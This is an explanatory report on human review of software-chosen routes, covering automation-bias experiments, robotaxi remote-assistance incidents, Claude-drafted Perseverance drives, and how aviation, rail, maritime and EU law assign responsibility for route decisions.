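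#### How an early recommendation changed the search

Nine of the ten pilots with the automatic version explored more than one direction, more than in either of the other groups. But several of them compared the routes unfairly. They worked out a western route, rejected it because it had moderate turbulence at some altitudes in the last third of the flight, and went back to the eastern route without considering what would happen if the forecast was wrong.

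One of these pilots compared the eastern route's time and fuel with the original plan's before looking at the weather. He later drew a western route, rejected it because of turbulence and accepted the recommendation. But when the researchers interviewed him afterwards, he said he would prefer the western route.

The wording of the recommendation may have contributed to this. The researchers told these pilots that the program's route was based on constraints of no turbulence and no precipitation, which may have led them to think that any acceptable route had to be free of turbulence. The main danger on the eastern route was that the storms might not follow the forecast, and the program had no figure for that risk.

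Drawing a route by hand helped some pilots notice this kind of danger. On an easier flight from the Portland area, the program's route passed north of a line of storms. Six of the ten pilots with the sketching-only version chose a route even farther north. To draw the route, they had to decide where to turn back toward the destination, and they noticed that an early turn would pass close to the forecast storm, so they asked what would happen if the storm moved farther than expected. Most of the pilots who had a computer-generated route looked at it on a national map and decided it was clear.

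#### The cost of planning without a recommendation

Pilots also made mistakes without a recommendation. On a flight from Oakland to Joliet, four of the ten pilots with the sketching-only version went south around a storm, which took about 8 minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel than going north. Three pilots in that group hadn't checked the wind map and so missed the headwinds to the south. Only one of the 20 pilots with the other versions went south.

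One pilot chose the poor eastern route to San Antonio without a suggestion from the program. He compared each point only with the other possible next points, so he never compared the eastern and western routes as a whole. Like the pilot with the automatic version, he said afterwards that the western route was better. Another pilot without recommendations went all the way around the storms to the east and used 24% more fuel than the western route required.

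A good recommendation can therefore save fuel and time, but a bad one can mislead people. The researchers picked the San Antonio flight as a case in which the program gave poor advice, so it shows the harm clearly but not how often pilots would meet such cases in ordinary work. For the other three flights, Smith and colleagues judged every route the pilots chose to be acceptable, though some were less efficient.

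Accepting a recommendation isn't always a sign of bias, because experts can disagree about the best route. On a flight from Albuquerque to New Orleans, 17 pilots went north of an isolated storm, 10 went south and 3 kept to the original route. The northern route was shorter, but the storm was moving slowly toward it. The southern route used about 2% more fuel, and some pilots thought the extra safety was worth it. The pilots were weighing safety against fuel, as an automated planner does when it assigns a weight to risk, and there was no agreed best route to judge their choices by.

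*Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* describes an identical experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who plan and monitor flights from the ground. The experiment examined when computer suggestions help or harm dispatchers' planning, and how well they recognize that a flight needs a new route. The results here are for the pilots.

### Telling people how confident the software is

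A route planner could warn people about doubtful recommendations by showing its confidence in each one. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* tested this with 131 students, who chose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on a mission. They did not choose a route, but they had to weigh travel time, fuel use and the chance that someone would discover the vehicle. Software recommended one of the two vehicles and was right 75% of the time.

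About half of the students also saw whether the software was "highly confident" or "somewhat confident". The researchers explained that these labels meant 90% and 60% confidence. Overall, the students who saw the labels were no better at using the recommendations than those who didn't.

People paid attention to the confidence labels. When the software was only somewhat confident, they took longer to decide and rejected more of its wrong recommendations. But they also rejected more of its correct ones, and they didn't get significantly better at telling the two apart.

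A 60% chance of being right is a reason to check a recommendation, but not to reject it automatically. The two labels appeared equally often, and recommendations were right 60% of the time when labelled "somewhat confident" and 90% of the time otherwise. A student who accepted every recommendation would therefore have been right 75% of the time. One who rejected every "somewhat confident" recommendation and accepted the rest would have been right 65% of the time, because only 40% of the rejections would have been correct.

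Confidence labels are more helpful when low confidence means that the software is probably wrong. The study contrasts its results with those of McGuirl and Sarter (2006), who gave pilots advice about ice forming on an aircraft in flight. Pilots who saw the system's changing confidence were less prone to automation bias than those who saw only its overall reliability. But the system's low-confidence advice was right just 25% of the time, so a pilot who always rejected it, as some reported doing, would be right three times out of four.

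The students also completed half of their 200 missions with a more detailed display of the software's calculations. This helped them accept more correct recommendations, decide faster and feel less burdened. It didn't help them reject more wrong ones, whereas reasons did in the first RoboLeader experiment.

One possible explanation is that the mistakes were harder to find in the vehicle task. RoboLeader's reason named a single danger, which people could check against the commander's messages. In the vehicle task, a mistake might be a missing symbol or a wrong number in one of three bar graphs. A display can make a recommendation look more convincing to someone who doesn't check every figure, even if the display contains all the evidence of a mistake.

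The students learned after every mission whether they and the software had been right, whereas a driver rarely finds out what would have happened on another route. The students also had nothing else to do during the task. Drivers are busier, and the researchers suggest that confidence information might be more useful to people who have less time to check.

### Why people accept bad recommendations

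The RoboLeader participants had plenty to distract them, but inattention doesn't seem to fully explain why they accepted wrong suggestions. Those who saw no reasons took an average of 8.0 seconds to accept a wrong suggestion and 7.5 seconds to reject one, so they weren't simply clicking "accept" as fast as possible. The pilots with the automatic version were even less passive. All ten checked the storm radar on the San Antonio flight, and nine explored more than one direction.

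Pausing the simulation wouldn't help participants who had missed relevant information before the suggestion appeared. For example, someone watching the cameras might not have noticed the commander's report that a bomb threat had cleared. In the second RoboLeader experiment, people with poorer working memory accepted more wrong suggestions, which fits this explanation. However, working memory accounted for only about 8% of the variation between people. Eye movements didn't differ significantly between the groups in the first experiment, but averages over a whole mission can't show whether someone read a particular message.

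In the second experiment, people who scored higher on a questionnaire meant to identify over-reliance on automation rejected more of RoboLeader's good suggestions and trusted it less. A company therefore can't treat automation bias as a fixed trait to screen for with this questionnaire.

People who saw the dangers on both routes accepted fewer wrong suggestions, so lack of information explains some mistakes better than inattention does. Reviewers can also reject a recommendation because they have an option the planner lacks. For example, some ship's officers wanted to contact the other vessels.

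But lack of information can't fully explain the results of the first RoboLeader experiment, because every group had what it needed to identify the wrong suggestions. The reasons probably helped people find the relevant fact among many messages. The pilots had the same weather data in all three versions, but each version led them to use it differently.

Accepting a recommendation can also be a reasonable bet. RoboLeader was right two-thirds of the time, so a participant who had missed the commander's message was more likely to be right by accepting than by rejecting. The participant should have read the message, but accepting was sensible after missing it.

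The two kinds of mistake also differ in severity. In the first experiment, accepting a wrong suggestion meant an unnecessary detour on a route that was supposedly at least as safe. Rejecting a good one could send the convoy toward a bomb. If that was ten times as bad as an unnecessary detour, a participant should have accepted any suggestion with more than a 1 in 11 chance of being right. The scoring counted both mistakes equally, so some of the apparent automation bias may have been caution.

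Caution alone doesn't explain why reasons made such a large difference, since the costs were the same for all three groups. A reason may have made people certain enough to reject a suggestion they would otherwise have accepted to be safe. It may also have reminded them of a message they had forgotten. The experiment tested how well people understood the situation, but scores didn't differ significantly between the groups.

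A more direct test would be to ask people, immediately after each time they wrongly accept a detour, whether the danger on the original route had cleared. Someone who didn't know had probably missed or forgotten the message. Someone who knew and still took the detour either trusted RoboLeader more than the commander or thought the added safety justified a longer drive.

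## Designing human review of route choices

A planner can change routes much faster than people can check them. Its designers have to decide which changes a person reviews, what that person sees and how long the vehicle waits for an answer. They also have to decide what happens if no answer comes, and whether the reviewer can stop the vehicle.

### Which changes need review

The simplest rule is to review every change. This doesn't depend on the planner's own risk figures, but at 3 minutes per change, a fleet with 2,000 route changes a day needs 100 hours of review daily, or nearly 7 hours each from 15 people. Most of those changes would be harmless, and it is hard for reviewers to stay alert when they approve almost every one.

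Reviewers could instead check only the changes that raise risk by more than a set amount. If 4% of the changes do, reviewers would have 80 to check, which would take 4 hours.

A review threshold can miss a large increase in crash risk that happens in small steps. Suppose the threshold is an increase of 4 serious crashes per million trips. In the three-route example, switching from C to A adds 6, so a person has to review it. But switching from C to B adds 3.5 and then switching from B to A adds 2.5, so the car can reach A without any review. The system can prevent this by comparing each new route with the last one a person accepted, instead of the one the car is on.

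Some route changes deserve review regardless of the risk figures, such as switches made after a risk limit is relaxed or switches to roads with no recent hazard data. A new weight or limit needs its own review before release because it affects every trip. In *Tracks Along the Longest Drive on Another World* (Verma, 2026), the chief engineer for robotic operations at JPL describes how the Perseverance team ran thousands of simulations before raising the rover's tilt limit to 24 degrees. Testing a limit this way before relaxing it is much better than letting software relax it in the middle of a drive.

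Reviewers can also save time by checking causes instead of individual routes. If one reported closure reroutes 300 vehicles, a reviewer can check the closure once and then look at where the traffic will go. But a mistake about the closure then affects all 300 vehicles.

#### What the threshold misses

The 4-hour scheme works only if the planner's risk estimates are roughly right. Suppose 20 of the 1,920 unreviewed changes are dangerous because hazard reports never reached the planner. Lowering the review threshold may not catch them, because missing data can make the new route look safer than the old one.

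A random sample gives reviewers a chance to find such errors. Checking 100 of the 1,920 changes takes 5 more hours and has a 66% chance of including at least one of the 20 dangerous changes. The sample protects few trips, because on average it includes only one dangerous change. But if the same fault produces 20 dangerous changes every day, five days of sampling have a better than 99% chance of including at least one.

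Those figures assume that reviewers recognize every dangerous route they see. If they recognize only half, the chance of finding one on the first day falls to 41%. If they see only the planner's data, they will probably find none, because they will lack the same reports the planner lacks.

Reviewers therefore need an independent hazard feed, such as a road authority's list of closures or readings from flood sensors. Suppose the feed flags 14 of the 20 dangerous changes and 40 harmless ones. Checking all 54 takes 2.7 hours, which brings the total to 11.7 hours a day, still far less than 100. However, reviewers can now find the other six dangerous changes only by luck.

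The feed also has to miss closures for different reasons than the planner's data does. If the planner misses 10% of closures and an unrelated feed misses 20%, about 2% of closures will be missing from both. If both get their reports from the same supplier, the feed could miss all of the 10% that the planner misses.

A good data feed should usually go straight into the planner, since withholding a flood report so that reviewers can test the planner against it would be hard to justify. But once the planner uses the feed, a reviewer can't use it as an independent check. Operators can still compare the planner's sources with each other, which may show that one of them has stopped reporting.

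### What the reviewer sees

The experiments described earlier suggest showing reviewers a short reason and the dangers on both routes. In practice, many reviewers get less. Robotaxi companies employ *remote assistants*, who respond when cars request guidance on how to proceed. Most of these requests concern a single obstacle or lane rather than a whole route, but the design problems are similar.

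On 3 February 2026, Senator Edward Markey wrote to the major autonomous vehicle companies about their remote helpers (Axios, *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Seven replied, including the truck company Aurora, whose answers are in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026).

The replies describe different displays. At Motional, the car stops and sends its situation and a proposed plan to a remote assistant, who can approve the plan or replace it with another path. Zoox's letter describes a tool that shows what the car detects, including sounds, and its planned action. Showing the planned action lets an assistant object to it, but also makes approval the easiest response.

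A car can instead send a remote assistant a narrow question, which is quick to answer but can hide the consequences. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, correctly stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. It then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, but hit nobody. These are preliminary findings from the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

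The board hasn't determined why the assistant answered incorrectly. A simple improvement would be to add the consequence to the question, such as "If you answer No, the car will pass the bus." A route reviewer asked to confirm that a road is open should likewise know that confirming it will send a truck down that road. The extra sentence takes time to read, but a wrong answer can do much more harm than a few seconds' delay.

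### Judging the routes before seeing the recommendation

A designer can hide the planner's choice until the reviewer has compared the routes. The software could show routes A and C, prompt the reviewer to name the main danger on each, and reveal its recommendation only after the reviewer has picked a route.

The experiment with airline pilots described earlier provides some support for this, although pilots without a recommendation made mistakes of their own. The experiment compared whole planning tools rather than the order in which pilots saw the same information, so it can't show how much a first judgment would help.

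If the extra step adds 2 minutes to each of the 80 reviews, the daily total rises from 4 hours to 6.7 hours. The extra time is probably worthwhile for a hazardous cargo route planned the night before, and for the random sample, where nobody is waiting, but a driver approaching a junction needs the recommendation immediately.

### How long there is to decide

A review must finish before the vehicle passes the last point where it can still take either route. At 60 mph, a 3-minute review has to start at least 3 miles before the turn, and any time the request spends in a queue adds to that distance.

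Daily averages don't show this problem. One reviewer can handle 80 route changes spread over a day, but if a storm produces 40 of them in an hour, reviewing them takes 2 hours. At the end of that hour, 20 are still waiting, and the last one won't be decided for about another hour.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat dark lights as four-way stops but sometimes request confirmation from a person. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the requests created a backlog. Some cars waited so long for answers that they added to the congestion. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services, and one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes.

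Such a backlog can form easily at Waymo's staffing levels. Two months later, Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported about 70 remote assistants on duty for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. That may be enough when few cars need help, but if every car needed help at once and each answer took 30 seconds, the last car would wait more than 21 minutes for its answer.

Hiring enough people for the busiest hour would leave most of them idle on ordinary days. Zoox monitors how busy its assistants are and can bring in more staff, move requests to another center or reduce the number of robotaxis available. Reducing the number of robotaxis makes riders wait longer, but it is the only one of these measures that still works when every assistant is busy.

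Waymo responded to the power cut by giving its cars more information about outages so they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This is a version of checking the cause once, and it should greatly reduce requests. It also removes some of the human checks Waymo had introduced as a precaution, so the company needs evidence that the cars perform as well without them.

Reviewers who treat each request separately can also miss how the requests affect one another. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some robotaxis were blocking others during the power cut, so clearing a street could depend on which car moved first. Similarly, reviewers of route changes could approve 50 detours that each seem sensible but all lead onto the same narrow road.

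Long shifts may also affect decisions. May Mobility's assistants get a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes of work, plus lunch, while Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts with breaks. In their replies, neither company gave error rates by hour of shift, which would show whether the difference matters.

### When nobody answers

If the deadline passes without an answer, the vehicle can take the new route, keep to the old one or stop.

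Taking the new route avoids delay, but it makes review optional in practice. A change risky enough to need approval goes ahead because the reviewer was busy. The planner's data is also most likely to be wrong during busy periods such as storms.

When a route change would raise risk, keeping to the old route is usually the better default, because the only loss is usually time. But if the old route has closed or flooded, the vehicle should leave it without waiting for permission.

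Stopping makes sense when neither route is known to be safe, provided there is somewhere safe to stop. Interiano describes a requirement that an unanswered request not affect a truck's safety, so the truck might pull off the freeway. The San Francisco power cut shows the limits of this default, because a stopped car may be safe for its passenger and still block an ambulance.

When reviewers miss the deadline for a route, the records should list the case as unanswered, not approved. Otherwise a team that misses half its deadlines could appear to approve nearly every route.

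### Whether the reviewer can stop the vehicle

Rejecting a detour doesn't help if the car is already on a dangerous road. The companies' replies to Markey show that the powers of remote staff differ greatly from company to company.

| Company | What remote staff can do |
|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice, with no remote driving |
| Motional | Approve or suggest a path, and in limited circumstances direct the car to stop safely |
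| Tesla | Change the destination or waypoints, and as a last resort drive the car at up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | Give advice that the car can reject; a special team can also prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph |

When Waymo replied in February 2026, it had never used its 2 mph tool outside training. Tesla's ability to change waypoints comes closest to route review because it lets a person send the car another way.

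A remote stop could help because a person may know about a hazard the car can't detect, but a sudden stop in a traffic lane can cause a crash, and the reviewer may be looking at an old picture. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car covers 26 feet in that time at 60 mph, but only about 4 feet at 10 mph. The report adds that nobody has established what delay would make remote advice dangerous.

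A command to pull over at the next safe place avoids most of the timing problem, because the car determines where to stop. But someone still has to know the command is needed. Waymo's assistants don't watch cars continuously, and a car that fails to recognize a construction zone won't request help with it. CBS News describes a passenger whose Waymo car sped up through a freeway construction zone in May 2026 with police behind it. It is unclear whether any remote assistant knew. An independent feed of road closures could alert staff in such cases even if the car doesn't request help.

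After California's freeway ban in November, Waymo said it would continue freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel. They can brake immediately, but the company needs one in every car.

#### Can the car reject bad advice?

All seven companies told Markey's office that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but the school bus incident shows why this protection is limited. A car can reject an assistant's suggestion to drive into a cyclist that its sensors detect. But this car requested help with the bus's signals because its own reading of them was uncertain, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer. A route planner that requests help to determine whether a road has flooded also has little basis for rejecting the answer.

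Markey's office also suggests the assistant may have lacked a US driver's license or received outdated information. Neither seems likely. The assistant was in Michigan, and the company's staff without US licenses are in the Philippines. The bus had its lights flashing and its stop arms out both when the car stopped and when it drove past, so a picture a fraction of a second old should have shown the same signals.

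### The Perseverance drives

The Mars drives of 8 and 10 December 2025 are an example of human review without time pressure. The rover stays where it is until engineers send a plan, so a slow review reduces driving time but doesn't leave the rover in danger.

The JPL engineers first gave Claude data and experience from years of driving the rover. Anthropic explains that Claude built the route from ten-metre segments, criticized and revised its own waypoints, and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language. The engineers then used ground-level photographs to refine the route between sand ripples. They also ran the commands on a virtual copy of the rover, in a simulation of more than 500,000 variables, to confirm that the commands suited its software and to predict any hazards. On Mars, AutoNav provided a further check between waypoints.

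These checks can catch different mistakes. Claude's review of its own work could catch a badly placed waypoint, but not a ripple missing from its images. A simulation could miss the same ripple if its terrain model came from those images. The photographs and AutoNav's cameras provided evidence from the ground. NASA describes Claude as using the same imagery and data that human planners rely on, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account that Claude hadn't seen the ground-level photographs. If Claude had seen them, the engineers' review would have been less independent.

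NASA's map of the second drive shows the rover's actual path closely matching the planned one through seven waypoints. This shows that a language model can draft a route that survives expert review and that a rover can follow. It doesn't show whether Claude's draft would have been safe without the engineers' corrections. The engineers also knew they were making history, and may have checked the route more carefully than they would on the hundredth drive.

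Two successful drives, covering 456 metres in all, are very little evidence of how often such plans fail. Even if 78% of them failed, two in a row would succeed about 5% of the time. Being 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 100 fail would require 299 drives without a failure. Nobody has published a comparison with routes that people planned over the same ground, either.

Later driving records don't fill this gap. Perseverance had driven 45.22 km by 11 October 2026, and the two December drives make up about 1% of that. Universe Today's *The Perseverance Rover Reaches Another Milestone* credits AutoNav with about 90% of the rover's distance, while The Straits Times' *NASA’s Perseverance rover breaks record for off-planet driving on Mars* quotes the project manager as crediting it with 90% of the rover's drives. Neither figure is evidence about Claude's waypoints. NASA doesn't appear to have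 announced a third drive planned by Claude. In October, Verma said the team was still "exploring" the use of generative models to help steer AutoNav along longer routes.

The engineers estimate that using Claude would halve the time needed to plan a route. That would leave more time for review, but it could also lead managers to expect twice as many drives from the same reviewers. A robotaxi company could use a similar process for decisions made in advance, such as which flood-prone roads to avoid, but not for a car waiting at a junction, where an assistant may have only seconds.

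### Measuring whether review works

A high approval rate could mean that the planner is good or that the reviewers aren't checking the routes. To tell which, an operator can plant routes with known errors among the real ones. A planted route might cross a closed bridge or rely on a hazard report that expired last week. The software has to withdraw each planted route after the reviewer decides, so that no vehicle follows it.

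A test of route reviewers should include planted good routes as well as planted wrong ones, since a reviewer who rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect score. It should record how many wrong routes the reviewer accepts, how many good ones the reviewer rejects and how long each decision takes.

A small test gives only a rough estimate of how often reviewers accept wrong routes. If they accept 10 of 50 planted wrong routes, the estimated rate is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 33%. At two planted routes a day, collecting 50 results takes 25 days. Planting more each day would be faster, but reviewers who see errors often may look harder for them, which would make the results too optimistic. Planted routes also take reviewers' time away from real ones, so an operator should stop using them during a surge.

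Planted routes can test reviewers only on errors that somebody thought of. Past mistakes are a good source of less obvious errors. May Mobility already turns poorly handled requests into simulations for training, and the same simulations could test reviewers who haven't seen them.

Waymo scores its assistants on correctness and handling time, and Tesla's letter describes random audits in which team leads judge whether staff took the right action. Audits use real cases, but if the assistant lacked a hazard report, the auditor may lack it too. Rewarding short handling times can also encourage people to approve routes without checking them.

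None of the seven replies gives a rate of wrong answers. Motional reports no crash or near-miss in which its remote staff played a part. That is reassuring, but it can't reveal most mistakes, because a wrong answer often does no harm. In Austin, for example, the assistant was wrong but there was no crash.

Average decision times can also mislead. If 95 answers take 10 seconds and 5 take 10 minutes, the average is under 40 seconds, although five vehicles probably missed their turns. A better measure, which should include time in the queue, is the share of answers that arrive before the vehicle has to commit to a route.

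An operator then has to weigh accepting wrong routes against rejecting good ones. Suppose 10 of the 80 flagged changes are wrong. One team accepts 20% of the wrong routes and rejects 5% of the good ones, so on an average day it lets 2 wrong routes through and blocks 3.5 good ones. A stricter team accepts 10% and rejects 30%, so it lets 1 through and blocks 21. The stricter team is better only if accepting a wrong route is more than 17.5 times as bad as rejecting a good one. That is probably true if the wrong route leads into a flood, but probably not if it leads to a slightly rougher road.

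## Who answers for a route

When a vehicle crashes on a route that software chose, four jobs may have contributed. People set the trade-off between time and risk, maintain the hazard data, and sometimes approve the route, and a driver or driving system then follows it. A robotaxi company may do all four jobs itself, while a delivery firm may share them with a software supplier.

### A crash on route A

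Suppose a delivery truck is on route C when the broken-down van adds 3 minutes, so the planner switches it to route A. The fleet manager set the weight of 2, a software supplier maintains the hazard data, a dispatcher approved the switch, and the driver took the new route. The truck then has a serious crash on A.

The crash alone doesn't show that switching from C to A was a bad choice. The truck would almost certainly have been fine on C, where only 2 trips in a million end in a serious crash, but a truck that crashed on C would almost certainly have been fine on A, too. An investigator has to judge people on what they knew, or should have known, when they made the choice.

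| Responsibility | Who holds it here | When that person or company answers for the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the trade-off | Fleet manager | The weight was too low to defend, or nobody checked its effects |
| Maintaining hazard data | Software supplier | A report of roadworks on A was missing, and the truck crashed there |
| Approving the route | Dispatcher | The notice revealed a problem, and the dispatcher had the time and authority to keep the truck on C |
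| Carrying it out | Driver | The driver was speeding or ignored a visible danger |

If the data was correct and everyone else was careful, the main question is whether the weight was reasonable. The planner chose a route with 6 more serious crashes per million trips to save 13 minutes, as a weight of 2 requires. A manager who chose that weight deliberately may be able to defend it. If 2 was the supplier's default and the manager never looked at it, the supplier and the manager should both have to explain why it was used.

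A missing hazard report matters most when the truck crashes because of that hazard. If the supplier lost the report of roadworks on A and the truck hits a barrier there, the connection is clear. If a tire bursts 5 miles before the roadworks, the missing report may have changed the route, but it had nothing to do with the danger that caused the crash. US courts often limit liability in a similar way, to the kinds of harm whose risk made the conduct careless.

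Several people can be at fault for one crash. A driver who speeds through unmarked roadworks doesn't excuse the supplier who lost the report.

### Airline dispatch

US law already divides responsibility for airline routes. *Flight Operations*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, makes the airline responsible for operational control, the authority to start, conduct and end a flight. For domestic flights, section 121.533 makes the captain and the dispatcher jointly responsible for preflight planning. Under *Responsibility for dispatch release*, in the same code, they may sign the release for a flight only if both believe it can be made safely.

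The dispatcher and the captain must both agree to release a flight. After takeoff, the dispatcher monitors the flight and passes on safety information, while the captain commands the aircraft. If either of them thinks the flight can't continue safely as planned, the dispatcher has to cancel or redispatch it. A trucking company could similarly require both the dispatcher and the driver to agree before a truck moves to a more dangerous route.

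The airline must also tell its staff about known hazards, such as icing, and restrict or suspend flights when it knows conditions are unsafe. Captains must report dangerous weather that they consider essential for other flights to know about. Named people are therefore responsible for hazard data, which is often not true of a road map.

These rules leave people to judge how much risk is acceptable. The signed release records that two people believed the flight was safe, but the dispatch sections don't require them to list the routes they rejected. The rules require a fuller record in emergencies, when a captain can deviate from them as far as safety requires but must send a written report of any deviation within 10 days of returning to home base.

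The rules apply to the airline, captain and dispatcher whether they planned the route with software or by hand. The software's supplier doesn't sign the release. For charter and other "supplemental" flights, the director of operations may delegate the work of starting or diverting a flight, but not the responsibility for it. The same principle is sensible for any company that delegates route planning to software.

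Legal authority can still be weak if an employer pressures the person who has it. Alaska Airlines Flight 261 crashed off California in 2000, killing all 88 people aboard. The National Transportation Safety Board later recommended that airlines stop suggesting that a flight continue to stay on schedule, according to a circular from the FAA, the US aviation regulator.

### Hazardous cargo on railways

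Rail rules require much more evidence about alternatives. Section 172.820, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Safety and Security Plans*, covers railways that carry certain dangerous cargo, such as more than 2,268 kg of certain explosives in one carload or a bulk container of a material that is poisonous to inhale. Each year, the railway must compare in writing its route with practicable alternatives, including the risk of a catastrophic release on each. It must then select the practicable route with the least overall safety and security risk.

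If A, B and C were railway lines, the railway would have to choose C even though A is 10 minutes faster, unless C was impracticable. This resembles strict priority for safety, but whether a route is "practicable" can depend on its cost. The comparison of routes must consider the economic effects of using an alternative, and regulators must consult on whether a safer route is economically practicable before they impose it. A railway could therefore give time or money a weight without writing it down as a number, since the Code of Federal Regulations' *Rail Risk Analysis Factors* allows the risk analysis to be quantitative, qualitative or both.

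The railway must keep its analysis and the reasons for its choice for at least two years, and show them to federal officials on request. Security rules restrict who else can see them, so people living beside the line usually can't check the analysis. State and local governments can't ban the cargo from a railway's line, although the railway must seek information from them about security risks.

This model works for regular traffic on a few known lines. It is too slow for a hazard that appeared this morning, because a railway has until the end of the following year to finish each annual analysis. It also applies only to railways. The truck carrying toxic gas in the earlier example would need a security plan under the same part of the rules, but not a route comparison.

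### The authority of a ship's master

SOLAS, the main international treaty on ship safety, protects the judgment of the master, the person in command of the ship. The International Maritime Organization's *Resolution MSC.153(78)* (2004) added regulation 34-1, which forbids the ship's owner, charterer or anyone else to stop the master from making a decision that, in the master's professional judgment, is necessary for safety at sea and protecting the marine environment. A charterer who wants the fastest crossing therefore can't order the master through a storm that the master thinks is too dangerous.

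The UK Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *Draft MGN 610 (M+F) Amendment 2 Navigation* (2026) confirms that this regulation applies to all ships, including fishing vessels and pleasure craft. It also describes weather routing, in which a ship receives an "optimum route" to avoid bad weather. This advice can improve safety, but the master may still reject it on safety grounds.

Regulation 34-1 doesn't require the master to compare routes or record the reasons for a decision. A separate SOLAS rule requires ships on international voyages to keep enough navigational records to reconstruct the voyage, but these may not show why the master rejected another route.

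Responsibility is harder to assign when software steers the ship itself. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) announced a code for autonomous cargo ships that took effect on 1 July 2026. The code is voluntary, but IMO expects a binding version to enter into force in 2032. Under the code, the master keeps overall responsibility at all times, even when not aboard.

Not every ship with a route planner falls under this code. According to the text in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th Session* (2026), a ship counts as autonomous only if it has autonomous or remotely operated technology that augments or replaces work the crew would otherwise do. More automation alone isn't enough. A program that only suggests routes to officers on the bridge probably doesn't qualify, though this is open to some argument because the code defines "control action"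 broadly enough to include analyzing information.

gCaptain, a shipping news site, lists the master's legal role, the duties of remote operators and liability for autonomous decisions among the issues that remained unresolved during IMO's review. Making the master responsible settles who is in charge, but not who pays if the software hid a hazard. A master on shore may know only what the data link and displays provide, and could be held responsible for a route without having the information to judge it.

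### Robotaxis and navigation apps

No equivalent rule requires two named people to sign for a robotaxi's route or a driver's phone directions. Several other laws may apply, depending on where the planner runs and how people use it.

#### Recalls and state rules

US recall law requires manufacturers to report and remedy any safety defects they find in vehicles and their equipment, though Waymo described its flooded-road recall as voluntary, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*. A planner built into a robotaxi is part of the vehicle, so a fault that repeatedly sent cars onto closed roads could lead to a recall. A phone app is harder to classify because it isn't part of any particular vehicle.

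A low weight on safety would also be difficult to treat as a defect. If the planner chooses route A because its owner values time highly, the software is working as designed, and regulators would have to show that the design itself creates an unreasonable risk. A recall can change the software, but it doesn't determine who compensates someone injured before the change.

State rules mainly cover permission to operate and traffic violations. Since July 2026, police in California have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. This makes the company answerable if its car enters a closed road, but not if the car takes a legal road with four times the crash risk of another. The state can still restrict where driverless cars go, as it did with the freeway ban. A person who follows an app's directions in an ordinary car is still the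 driver, and can't use those directions as a defense for going the wrong way down a one-way street.

#### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has detailed rules on logs and human oversight, but many route planners will fall outside them. First, the software has to count as AI. A conventional search with road weights set by hand may not, but a planner that learns them from past trips probably does. The system must also be "high-risk", a category that includes safety components used to manage road traffic. A city's system for diverting cars away from accidents could qualify, but a navigation app for individual drivers probably doesn't.

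Planners built into cars, aircraft, trains and ships fall largely under the EU's separate safety laws for those products. The Act's high-risk requirements mostly don't apply to them directly, so a robotaxi company can't assume that the Act sets its duties for route review.

If a system does qualify as high-risk, Article 12 requires it to log events automatically. Article 14 requires it to be designed so that people can understand and reject its output and stay aware of automation bias. Organizations that use the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must generally keep any logs they control for at least six months. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 delayed these duties until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for managing road traffic, and until 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems covered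 by product-safety laws.

#### Lawsuits over directions

Lauren Rosenberg sued Google after a car hit her in Park City, Utah, while she was following its walking directions along a busy road. In 2011 a Utah trial court dismissed her claim against Google, ruling that the company owed her no duty of care. Trial court rulings don't bind courts elsewhere.

Philip Paxson died in 2022 after driving off a collapsed bridge in Hickory, North Carolina. His family's lawsuit, filed the following year, alleges that Google Maps directed him over the bridge even though people had reported the collapse to Google. It also names companies that the family considers responsible for the bridge. The allegations show how responsibility for a map and for a physical barrier can overlap, since either an accurate map or a barrier across the road might have kept Paxson off the bridge.

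Courts have treated publishers of aeronautical charts more strictly. In *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a US appeals court explained that such charts are technical tools, like a compass, and can count as products under liability law, unlike the contents of a book about mushrooms. Turn-by-turn directions seem closer to a chart than to a book, because drivers act on them immediately. But a court could distinguish a free app for the public from a chart sold to pilots, and neither analogy settles whether directions are defective if they send drivers along a slightly more dangerous road.

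### Blaming the reviewer

People disagree about how much to blame a reviewer who approves a dangerous route. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes two ways this can happen. In *weak automation bias*, a person follows the software without checking readily available evidence that contradicts it. In *strong automation bias*, the person considers that evidence and follows the software anyway.

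Suppose route A comes with a notice that its roadworks report has disappeared and its hazard data is 9 hours old. A dispatcher who approves the route without reading the notice shows weak automation bias. It is strong automation bias if the dispatcher reads the notice, suspects that the data feed has failed, and approves the route anyway because the planner is usually right.

Jovchevski and colleagues associate the weak form with negligence. When lives are at stake, a reviewer who has the evidence and a duty to check it should know better. They object to the strong form because the reviewer gives up the independent judgment the job exists to provide. There is a good practical case for holding such reviewers responsible, because other people rely on the check and can't do it themselves.

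The opposing view is that reviewers are often blamed for other people's decisions. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A dispatcher may have to review 40 requests in an hour, on a screen that shows only arrival times, for a manager who questions every rejection. Calling that dispatcher the final decision-maker protects the people who chose the staffing, the screen design and the balance between speed and safety.

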